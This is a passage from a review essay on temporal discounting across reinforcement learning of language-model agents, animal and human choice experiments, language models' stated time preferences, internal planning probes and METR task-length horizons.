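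| Discount on correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| γ = 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| γ = 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| γ = 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

With γ = 0.99, the model did worse on all four tests after training than before. It also wrote "alternatively" more often in its reasoning and quickly dropped any approach that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before the answer received much reward, so training undervalued the steps that led up to them. The weights for γ = 0.99 in the first table support this.

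However, their reward scheme allows a second explanation. The model could lose up to 10 points for a wrong answer, and discounting shrinks a late penalty just as it shrinks a late reward. A model that expects to be wrong can therefore gain by delaying its answer, for example by trying one approach after another. The scheme already favoured long wrong answers over short ones at γ = 1, and a low γ would have strengthened this effect.

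With γ = 1 for the correctness reward, lowering the repetition penalty's discount from 1 to 0.999 improved three of the four scores. The penalty should teach the model to avoid the repeated words, not the reasoning 2,000 tokens earlier, and a lower discount weakens its effect on those earlier tokens.

The two experiments apply the discount in different places. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for the whole answer by γᴷ, and GRPO then gives every token the same credit, so the first step of the reasoning counts as much as the last. In the experiment by Yeo and colleagues, the early steps lose nearly all their credit. Setting γ = 0.99 can therefore favour short answers in one program and neglect early decisions in another. Shen and colleagues describe a third case, in which some programs leave the final reward undiscounted and use a γ slightly below 1 only when estimating how much each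 token helped, to reduce noise.

### Credit by token and by turn

In each turn, an agent that uses tools writes a complete output, such as a search query, and the environment replies. A task with 20 turns of 200 tokens each contains 4,000 token choices, but the agent gets new information from the environment only 20 times. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked which of these units, tokens or turns, training should use to pass credit back.

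A search agent was trained together with a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. In about 2,000 runs of one such agent, differences between turns typically accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within a run.

PPO usually estimates a token's advantage, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected, by adding up later changes in the critic's prediction:

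advantage = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the change in the prediction at the token itself, δ₁ the change at the next token, and so on. The formula assumes γ = 1. Although the decay factor λ looks like a discount, it controls how much training relies on the critic. If the critic were exactly right, λ would not affect the average estimate, whereas a γ below 1 would still change the goal.

With an imperfect critic, a low λ can still give an early decision too little credit. Suppose the agent finds the answer in turn 9 because of a query it wrote in turn 4, and the critic's prediction rises by 0.5. With λ = 0.95 per token and 200 tokens per turn, the query gets almost no credit for that rise. With λ = 0.8 per turn, it gets 0.8⁵ × 0.5, or about 0.16.

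Ren and colleagues' method first calculates one advantage per turn in this way. It then adjusts the credit of the turn's individual tokens, using a separate decay of 0.95 per token, and keeps the turn's average unchanged. If a turn's advantage is 0.3 and the local estimates for its three tokens are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, the tokens receive 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2.

With γ = 1, the objective is the same whether we count time in tokens or turns, but with a lower γ it would differ, for the same reason that discounting per decision differs from discounting per step.

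On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web searches, the method raised the success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters to 48.1%, compared with 40.9% for PPO and 43.8% for the best other method. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 50.3%, 45.2% and 46.7%. Part of the gain came from a second change, which limits each training update by how much it alters the probability of a whole turn. Without this change, the smaller model scored 45.7%.

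The smaller model scored 41.8% when credit was passed back by turn and every token in a turn received the same amount. This was less than a point above PPO, so most of the improvement came from dividing credit more finely within turns. Raising λ from 0.80 to 0.85, which carries credit further across turns, lowered the score to 46.4%, and reducing it to 0.60 gave 47.5%. Ren and colleagues ran each setting only once and evaluated the best checkpoint from each run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

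### Planning aids

Even with γ = 1, an agent with a short look-ahead can lose more reward the longer its task lasts. Suppose the task lasts 1,000 steps and the agent looks nine steps ahead, without a value function for what lies beyond. Every ten steps, it can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait for a reward of 10 on the tenth step. The larger reward is always beyond its look-ahead, so it takes the 1 a hundred times and ends with 100 instead of 1,000.

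An agent that looks 99 steps ahead would avoid these traps. It would miss the larger reward only if that reward came at least 100 steps after the choice. If the choice recurs every 100 steps, the agent faces it only ten times and loses 90 in total instead of 900. For repeated choices like this one, the possible loss grows with the length of the task divided by the look-ahead. A single irreversible choice can cause a larger loss, for example if waiting would have unlocked a reward on every later step.

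A tool-using agent also has to decide how much of its plan to fix in advance. It can write out a whole sequence of calls before making any of them, or choose each call after seeing the previous result. If a task takes ten calls and each has a 5% chance of returning something that makes the rest of the plan useless, a fixed plan succeeds about 60% of the time. If the agent chooses call by call and can recover from four out of five such results, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

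Writing the whole plan first has advantages too. The agent has to consider the tenth call before making the first, whereas an agent that picks each call for its immediate usefulness can reach a dead end. Planning first also takes less computation. If the prompt and each result are 1,000 tokens long, an agent that chooses call by call reads 55,000 tokens over ten calls, unless its software reuses earlier work. An agent that plans everything at the start reads 1,000. An agent can combine the two approaches by writing a plan and revising it when a result is unexpected. It then needs to judge when revision is worthwhile, and the models that Qian and colleagues gave an exact simulator were weak at this.

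### The context window as a separate limit

When an agent chooses its tool calls one at a time, each result adds to the text the model has to process. The context window is the most text the model can process at once. The model loses access to anything that no longer fits, no matter how much weight the objective gives to future rewards.

The context window can limit training even without tools. When Yeo and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and used γ = 1, their models' reasoning grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then collapsed because many responses were cut off before giving an answer. With the same number of training examples, a model with an 8,000-token window did better than models with 4,000-token and 16,000-token windows. Yeo and colleagues take the weaker result at 16,000 tokens as a sign that a model needs more training to use a longer window.

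External memory offers a way round the limit. *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent two extra actions. One moves material from the context into an outside store and leaves a short summary with labels showing where each item is. The other uses a label to retrieve an item word for word. If the summary takes 300 tokens and the agent retrieves at most five items of 1,000 tokens each, it can decide from at most 5,300 tokens, however long its history is. Wang and colleagues prove that such an agent can do as well as one that sees its whole history, provided the summary always points to the items that matter, but they don't prove that training will produce such summaries.

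They tested the agent on a harder version of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent could look around the room only once, and its software cut every summary to 300 tokens, so it often had to retrieve the names of places and objects from the store. It was rewarded for completing the task and penalised for letting the context grow beyond 8,000 tokens, repeating tool calls unnecessarily or writing them incorrectly.

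| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 24.2% | 85.6% |
| Peak working context (tokens) | 16,934 | 9,634 |
| Times the agent moved material to the store, per task | about 6.5 | about 3 |
| Times it retrieved something, per task | about 1 | 6 to 7 |

The untrained agent had the same store, so the experiment measures the benefit of training, not of the store. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the game. The change in retrieval is better evidence about memory. Before training, the agent stored material but rarely retrieved it.

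Training also had to reward the agent for storing information it would need only much later. Wang and colleagues split each run into segments wherever the agent had compressed its context, and gave every segment the same final reward. An early decision to store information therefore got as much credit as the last action.

### Learning what to remember

Giving the whole run one reward causes a problem when memory lasts through many conversations. Suppose one copy of an agent deletes the user's address in session 3 and another doesn't, then both make the same good edit to their notes in session 10. The copy that deleted the address gets a lower final score, so GRPO gives its session 10 edit less credit. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving the memory as it stood before a session and running the session several times from that point. Any difference in score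 must then come from what the agent did in that session.

The agent reads a long series of conversations and decides which facts to add, change or delete in its memory. A separate model then answers questions using that memory. The agent's reward depends on how well those answers match the correct ones, with a deduction if the memory grows too large.

Yan and colleagues combine two versions of this reward. The first tests the memory after the last session, which extends the objective across sessions. It shows whether a fact from session 3 survived to session 32, but it also picks up the effects of every other edit. The second tests the memory straight after the repeated session, so it is less noisy but can't show whether the agent later overwrites a fact. Choosing between them resembles choosing γ, where a longer horizon also brings more noise.

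Yan and colleagues trained first on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32, because early mistakes carry over into later sessions. With only two long training conversations, their system did better than earlier memory systems. In one comparison, a trained model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from the memory, and its answers matched the wording of the correct ones more closely than those of an untrained model with 120 billion parameters. The earlier systems had memories too, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having one either.

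In *MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a new summary of what it has learned at every step, instead of using an outside store. At the next step it sees only the question and the previous step, including that summary. It receives the usual reward for a correct final answer, and also an immediate reward for each summary, based on how likely the summary makes the correct answer. The immediate reward shortens the credit assignment for writing a summary to a single step, rather than the rest of the task.

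The tasks required the agent to search for the answers to several questions in one run. Li and colleagues' agent had an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, 26 points higher than the model it started from, and used 68% fewer tokens. Compared with the best earlier method, it scored 7 points higher and used 73% fewer tokens. The gain over the starting model again includes the effect of training in general, because the agent had also learned from about 10,000 successful runs by GPT-4.1. The method requires the designer to know the correct answers during training. The agent also can't recover a detail it has left out of a summary, whereas the system by Wang and colleagues stores the original text.

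None of these three memory experiments varies the discount, and neither Ayoub and colleagues nor Yeo and colleagues give their models an external memory, so none of this work measures how discount and memory interact. In theory, the interaction would depend on how the training program applies γ. If it discounts each token by its distance from the reward, as Yeo and colleagues do, then at γ = 0.9999 a note written 50,000 tokens before the end receives 0.7% of the final reward as credit. Training might then teach the agent to stop writing notes, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the memory was useless. If the program discounts the whole answer and spreads the credit evenly, as Ayoub and colleagues do, the note would receive as much credit as any other part of the run and would lower the reward only by adding length.

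## Choice tests on people, animals and language models

In a choice test, the experimenter offers a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later, and looks for the amounts or delays at which the chooser has no preference. Psychologists developed these tests with pigeons and rats and adapted them for people. Since about 2025, several groups have also given them to language models.

### How to measure a discount curve

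In a common version for people, the later reward stays fixed and the immediate one changes. *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers* (2025) began with a choice between a hypothetical $8,000 in one month and $4,000 now. The immediate offer then rose to $6,000 if the participant chose to wait and fell to $2,000 if they didn't. The adjustments shrank with every choice, and after eight choices the immediate offer was close to the participant's indifference point, the immediate amount they value as much as the delayed $8,000. The experimenters then repeated the procedure with delays of six months, one year, two years and four years.

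Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 in one month and $80 now, between $100 in six months and $45 now, and between $100 in a year and $30 now. We can solve for γ and k at each point. At six months, 0.45 = γ⁶ gives γ = 0.875, and 0.45 = 1/(1 + 6k) gives k = 0.204. To fit a curve to all the points, we choose the single γ or k that minimises the sum of squared errors.

| Delay | Indifference point | γ from this point alone | k from this point alone | Best exponential (γ = 0.887) | Best hyperbola (k = 0.208) |
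|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $80 | 0.800 | 0.250 | $89 | $83 |
| 6 months | $45 | 0.875 | 0.204 | $49 | $44 |
| 12 months | $30 | 0.905 | 0.194 | $24 | $29 |

The squared errors add up to about 129 for the exponential and 10 for the hyperbola. The exponential fits poorly because this person seems more patient at longer delays, so a γ that suits the first month is too low for the year.

A good fit doesn't prove that the person computes a hyperbola, since many other curves also fall quickly at first and slowly later. The fit also assumes that $80 is worth exactly 80% as much as $100 to this person.

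### Pigeons, rats and people

Animals have to learn the amounts and delays by experiencing them. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) describes a typical set-up in which one lever gives a rat one food pellet immediately and another gives two pellets after three seconds. On many trials only one lever is available, so the rat learns what each does. On the remaining trials it can choose between them.

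The psychologist James Mazur kept both amounts fixed and adjusted the delay of the larger reward. The delay grew when the animal kept choosing that reward and shrank when the animal kept rejecting it, until the two options were equally attractive. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, explain how this procedure separates the two curves. Let the smaller reward be A at delay d and the larger one B at delay D. Setting their discounted values equal gives

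exponential: D = d + ln(B/A)/ln(1/γ)

hyperbola: D = (B/A)·d + (B/A − 1)/k

If the smaller reward, A, is delayed by one more second, an exponential discounter will wait one more second for the larger reward, B, while a hyperbolic discounter will wait B/A more seconds. With rewards of 2 and 4, k = 0.2 per second and γ = 0.87 per second, both will wait up to five seconds for the larger reward when the smaller one is immediate. When the smaller reward is ten seconds away, the exponential discounter will wait up to 15 seconds for the larger one and the hyperbolic discounter up to 25.

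In Mazur's pigeons, the delay they would accept for the larger reward rose by more than one second for each second added to the smaller reward's delay, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. This pattern also produces preference reversals, which *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* (2006) describes as common in people and animals.

Discount rates differ enormously between tests. For rats choosing between rewards up to 16 seconds apart, *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails* (2024) found a k of about 0.08 per second, so a reward loses half its value in about 12 seconds. A typical k for people choosing between sums of money is 0.013 per day, so the money loses half its value in 77 days. But the rats waited through each delay before getting food, whereas people in such tests usually read about money they may never receive, so the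 comparison is weak evidence about which species is more patient.

Animals also put off work. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes an experiment in which Mazur let pigeons choose between pecking 5 times after 6 seconds and pecking more times after 20 seconds. They accepted up to 30 pecks to delay the work by 14 seconds. If every peck is equally unpleasant, no hyperbola of the form 1/(1 + kt) can explain this, because it gives the later pecks at least 6/20 of the weight of the earlier ones, which would justify at most 16 pecks. An exponential with γ = 0.88 per second would justify 30.

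The food experiments may not measure time preference at all. Experimenters usually add a pause after the reward so that trials last equally long whatever the animal chooses. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019) discusses the possibility that animals underestimate this pause. Suppose every trial lasts ten seconds, and a rat can have one pellet immediately or two after three seconds. Waiting earns twice as much food per second. But if the rat ignores the pause and counts only the delay plus one second for pressing the lever and eating, taking the immediate pellet seems to earn 1 pellet per second and waiting seems to earn 2/4 = 0.5. The apparent rate for a reward A at delay t is A/(1 + t), which is a hyperbola with k = 1, even though this rat is only trying to maximise food per second.

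Two findings support this explanation. Animals discount less when a signal marks the length of the pause or a small reward follows it. They also come closer to the best long-run rate of reward in foraging tasks, where they decide when to leave a patch of food that is running out. Discount curves fitted to their choices between levers predict their foraging poorly.

People often discount hyperbolically, but the curve can change with the task. The 2006 experiment limited participants' total time, so waiting for one reward left less time to earn others. Most of them discounted exponentially, and the strategy that earned the most was also exponential, with a similar rate.

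### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

Averaging exponential discount curves can produce a hyperbolic one, and brain recordings suggest that animals' neurons supply the curves for such an average. Dopamine neurons respond when a reward, or a signal that predicts one, is better than expected. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 of these neurons in eight mice. Each of four odours signalled that water would arrive after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). The researchers plotted a neuron's response to the odour against the delay to obtain its discount curve.

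An exponential fitted single neurons better than a hyperbola did, but the neurons' discount factors varied widely. Two example neurons had γ = 0.72 and γ = 0.34 per second. Neurons' discount factors in this task correlated with those in a second task, which suggests that the discount factor is a stable property of the cell.

Having several discount rates also lets the brain separate the size of a reward from its delay. A single neuron may respond equally to a small reward soon and a large one later. But for a reward two seconds away, the value at γ = 0.72 is (0.72/0.34)², or about 4.5, times the value at γ = 0.34, whatever the size of the reward. Masset and colleagues reconstructed the expected time of the water from the neurons' combined responses better than they could with a model that gave every neuron the same discount factor.

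Studies of other species have also found discounting at more than one rate. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, discount future reward at different rates. In monkeys, *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (2020) describes one neuron whose activity was best fitted by a discount factor (γ) of 0.66 and another that reflected only immediate reward. These results helped motivate Samiei and colleagues' agent, which combines ten discount factors.

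However, the mice in the odour task never chose between an early reward and a late one. The recordings show that the brain represents several discount rates, but they do not show that averaging these rates makes animals discount hyperbolically when they choose.

### Language models offered money now or later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller amount later. The later amount ranged from 0.5 to 30 times as much, and the delay from 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices to find the multiple at which the model was indifferent between the two options. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in 12 months, its discount at 12 months is 1/2.

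A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discounts closely, and an exponential fitted them poorly. In models with greater general ability, measured by a broad knowledge test, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But the shape of the curve isn't enough to show this, because the weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month leaves 8% of a reward's value after a year, while an exponential with γ = 0.99 per month leaves 89%.

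A hyperbola can also fit better than an exponential when a model is following a crude rule. Suppose a model always wants double the money for delays of up to a year and triple for longer ones. At delays of 1, 3, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months, the best hyperbola differs from the model's discounts by 0.16 on average and the best exponential by 0.22, so neither describes the rule well. The close fit for GPT-4o is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison between the two curves. Mazeika and colleagues also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend applies only to the models they kept.

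Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) looked at this consistency in *Sparks of Rationality*. They gave Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days. They estimated how the delay and the premium (the percentage by which the later reward was larger) affected the probability of choosing the later reward. A sensible chooser should want a larger premium for a longer delay.

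Most of the models did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, accepted smaller premiums for longer delays. Qwen3-8B showed the pattern with and without written reasoning, though it required different premiums in the two modes.

The questions may explain part of the odd pattern. One set had delays of at most 42 days and premiums of 17% to 43%. Longer delays appeared only in the other set, where premiums ranged from about 2% to 143%. If a model's response to the premium doesn't follow the assumed formula, some of the resulting error can end up in the estimate for delay. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B answered the same questions sensibly.

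### Instructions and internal activations

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions can change these choices. The researchers gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to return only the number of the first choice where it would take the later reward. The researchers converted that number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then told the model to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and measured the difference in discount factor, which could be at most 0.33.

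Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the maximum. GPT-4o shifted in the wrong direction. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B gave scattered answers to the same question. The two responsive models also became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient when the prompt described a disaster. No model's answers depended on whether its character lived in Iran, the United States or Europe.

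Both responsive models were trained to reason before answering, which may have helped them work out which question number matched the instruction, but two models are too few to separate this from other differences. The format also requires a single switch, so it can't show whether a model would go back and forth if it answered the eight questions separately. And a model becoming patient when told to tells us little about what it prefers without the instruction.

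Other researchers have changed a model's choices by altering its internal activity. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. In one method, activation patching, they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checked how much this changed the choice. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. All the methods that could examine attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different words, singled out layer 24.

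Adding a "long-term" direction to the activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which shows that activity in these layers can influence the choice. But the layers make up about half the network, and the reliability of a chain of reasoning, an unrelated quantity, could be read from many of them. The patching comparison with no stated deadline, which comes closest to testing a spontaneous preference, used only ten pairs of prompts.

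In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026), the latter of whom also worked on the previous study, steered the larger Qwen3-32B. They derived a direction from answers about short-term and long-term plans, then tested it on a different task, in which a user asks the model whether to accept some money now or more money later. The delays ran from one hour to ten years, and the later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one.

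Without steering, the model's indifference multiple averaged 2.67 across the delays. Strong steering at layer 40 raised it to 8.34 when directed towards the short term and lowered it to 1.12 when directed towards the long term. Steering in a random direction at the same strength had smaller, inconsistent effects, so the shift isn't just a result of disturbing the network. Mráz and Shenk caution that the direction may also represent related ideas, such as urgency or abstraction, because long-term answers tend to be more abstract.

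### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Many, inconsistent ones excluded | $1,000 now or up to 30 times as much within five years | Hyperbola fits better in more capable models |
| Tak and colleagues | Six, with 4 to 70 billion parameters | Up to 2.4 times as much within 180 days | Most don't want more for waiting longer |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | 12 | One switch point in a list of eight choices | Two models follow instructions about time |
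| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-4B | Fixed questionnaire, then a search for the switch point | Patient in the first test, much less so in the second |
| Mráz and Shenk | Qwen3-32B | Advice on up to 100 times as much within ten years | Average indifference multiple of 2.67, easily shifted |

Mazeika and colleagues seem to disagree with Tak and colleagues about whether models discount sensibly. Much of the conflict disappears once we account for the models that Mazeika and colleagues excluded, since these may resemble the ones that Tak and colleagues found inconsistent. The range of offers also matters, because a model that responds only to large differences can produce a smooth curve when the later sum is up to 30 times larger, but may look erratic when it is never more than 2.4 times larger. Ability probably contributes too, but size alone doesn't explain the results, since Qwen3-8B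 did better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the test method affects the result, because they tested the same model in two ways. They first used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 per day, compared with 0.013 for people, which would make it about five times as patient. They then varied the later amount in each question until the model's answer changed. This gave a median k of 0.018, slightly less patient than people, with values for single questions as high as 0.657.

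When the model had to explain its reasoning first, it switched to the later reward in only 10 of the 27 questions, even though the search raised that reward to as much as 20 times the immediate amount. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate needs or opportunities. Asking Qwen3-8B to explain itself had the opposite effect, raising the number of questions with a switch point from 8 to 12. A single k describes both models poorly because their results are so unstable.

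Newer and larger models do better on at least one related test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first could meet. Qwen3-4B chose the option that missed the deadline about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The test measures whether a model can reason about a deadline, and a model with any discount rate could pass it.

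### What a stated choice can show

A language model trained with γ = 1 can still answer questions about money like a hyperbolic discounter. That γ applies to the model's own reward, with delay measured in tokens or turns. The $1,000 in a test question is not a reward to the model, and no time passes for it between "now" and "in 12 months". If the model explicitly maximised money with γ = 1, it would take $1,001 in ten years over $1,000 today. Hyperbolic answers are evidence that it is not such a maximiser, but they are what we would expect from a network that has learned from human writing about money.

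The questionnaire results support this reading. In human data, people addicted to heroin have a discount rate (k) of 0.025, about twice that of the comparison group. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to play a patient addicted to heroin and explain its choices, it chose the later reward in 22 of 27 questions, often mentioning recovery and self-control. It once chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately. The model seems to have drawn on texts about people in treatment instead of reproducing how such patients choose.

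Discounting money can also be good advice. At 5% interest, $1,000 today grows to $1,629 in ten years, so even a patient person should take the $1,000 now over any smaller sum then. Over the delays that Mráz and Shenk used, 5% interest would justify an average multiple of about 1.09. The unsteered model's multiple was far higher, at 2.67, while strong long-term steering brought it close, to 1.12. But the user in their prompt asked what to do, so the model may have been guessing at an ordinary person's needs.

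Even a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice. In one test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today, gave a reason, and then answered "later".

Mráz and Shenk also tested whether their direction affects planning. They had the steered model write travel itineraries for 180 requests and counted how many common-sense requirements the plans met. Moderate long-term steering improved the score, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering lowered it. The direction therefore affects more than answers about money. But writing an itinerary involves no choice between an early reward and a late one, so the result doesn't show how the model would discount rewards as an agent.

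A more direct test would give the same model a money questionnaire and a task like the robot's fork, where it can stop early for a small reward or work through many more steps for a larger one. If steering or instructions shifted the model's choices in both in the same direction, its stated preference would be more likely to reflect something that also guides its actions. None of these five studies includes such a task.

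## Look-ahead inside current models and the length of task they finish

Choice tests measure how a model weighs sooner payments against later ones, but not how far ahead it plans before it acts. To study planning, researchers search a network's internal activity for signs of words or moves it hasn't produced yet, or ask a model to predict several of its own actions at once. Separate studies measure how long a task a model can finish.

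### Future words in present activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A probe is a small separate model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to read one fact from those activations. To look for planning in a chess network, for example, we could record its activations in 10,000 positions and train a probe to predict the move the network will play two turns later. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the activations contain information about that move.

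But the network may not use this information, and a powerful probe may itself compute the later move from the board position. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the later output changes, as in the activation-patching experiments on choices about money.

Early studies looked for future moves in networks that play chess or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and for future words in language models. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, object that this work fixed the distance in advance, needed a new probe for each task or covered only a narrow area. Their own method labels one prediction at a time. It breaks the activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to stand for a recognisable word or idea. A model counts as planning for a later token if, while it predicts the next one, some feature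 meets two conditions:

- The later token is among those that the feature promotes most strongly.
- Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

If suppressing the feature matters only just before the token appears, they call it improvisation.

One of their tests was a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Earlier research had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it starts the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B also completed the couplet with "habit", but no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

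The same small model did plan in some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. A feature was already promoting that "1" eight tokens earlier, when the model was predicting a comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In other problems, and even at neighbouring tokens of the same program, the model improvised.

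Some of these examples could be explained another way. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the feature that promoted a later "2" first appeared in the network's lowest layer, on the word "find" near the start of the text, more than 160 tokens before the formula. Suppressing that feature may have changed how the model understood the question rather than removed a plan. Nainani and colleagues also exclude cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may be attending to it there.

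In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measure average look-ahead without a probe. They compress blocks of activations into a small set of codes, then calculate the mutual information between the code for the text so far and the codes for later tokens. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if the code for the text so far determines which of two equally likely continuations will follow, the mutual information is one bit.

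When local grammar determined most of the text, the activations mostly carried information about the next token and those close to it. In path-finding tasks, where an early step is right only if it leads to the goal, the activations also carried information about tokens further ahead. They retained some information about correct paths that the model didn't take. Training a model to predict several tokens at once only slightly increased its look-ahead.

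Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare its values only within a single experiment. Present and future activations can share information simply because both depend on the same prompt. The interventions by Nainani and colleagues address this problem but cover far fewer cases.

Both studies look at what a model computes internally, before it writes anything. Current models often reason in text first, so a model that looks only eight tokens ahead internally can still write a plan for the next fifty actions and follow it. How far ahead it plans then depends on how well it can predict the results of those actions.

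### Predicting several actions at once

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested this kind of written planning in 12 models that handle both text and images. In one part, each model saw an unfinished run, including the results of its tool calls so far, and had to give the next one, two or three actions. Another model judged whether the proposed actions were sound. Every model was less accurate when it had to give more actions.

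A fall like this can happen even if a model is as accurate on the third action as on the first. If it gets each action right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get two in a row right 64% of the time and three in a row 51%. To show that look-ahead itself weakens, a study would have to find lower accuracy on later actions when each is scored individually. Later actions may also depend on results that nobody could predict, such as what a web search will return.

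In a second part, the models had to write a complete plan before making any calls.

| Model | Next one to three actions | Complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 49.6% | 10.7% |

The two columns use different cases, but Sun and colleagues also found a gap when they compared both kinds of planning on the same 300 cases. The gap is 38 percentage points for GPT-4o (2024) and three for GPT-5 (2025). All 12 models are at least a year old, so the strongest current models may no longer have this gap.

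### How METR measures task length

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the task-completion time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The measure mostly uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate, often from an expert. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that we can rewrite as

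p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. When t = h, this chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β = 1 and a sixteenth if β = 0.5.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so doubling a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as doubling it from eight to sixteen. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the 50% horizon at about 4 minutes for a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 2 hours for o3 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Among models released since 2023, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes.

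These horizons are in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand unrelated one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

The simplest theory of why longer tasks are harder is that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If this failure rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

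e^(−λt) = γᵗ, with γ = e^(−λ).

This is the formula for exponential discounting, which can also come from a constant hazard rate. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the hazard rate λ is about 0.1% per minute of human work and the discount factor γ is about 0.999. The theory has one free parameter, so the 50% horizon fixes the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon must be ln(1.25)/ln 2, or 32%, of the 50% horizon, which gives 3 hours 52 minutes for Opus 4.6.

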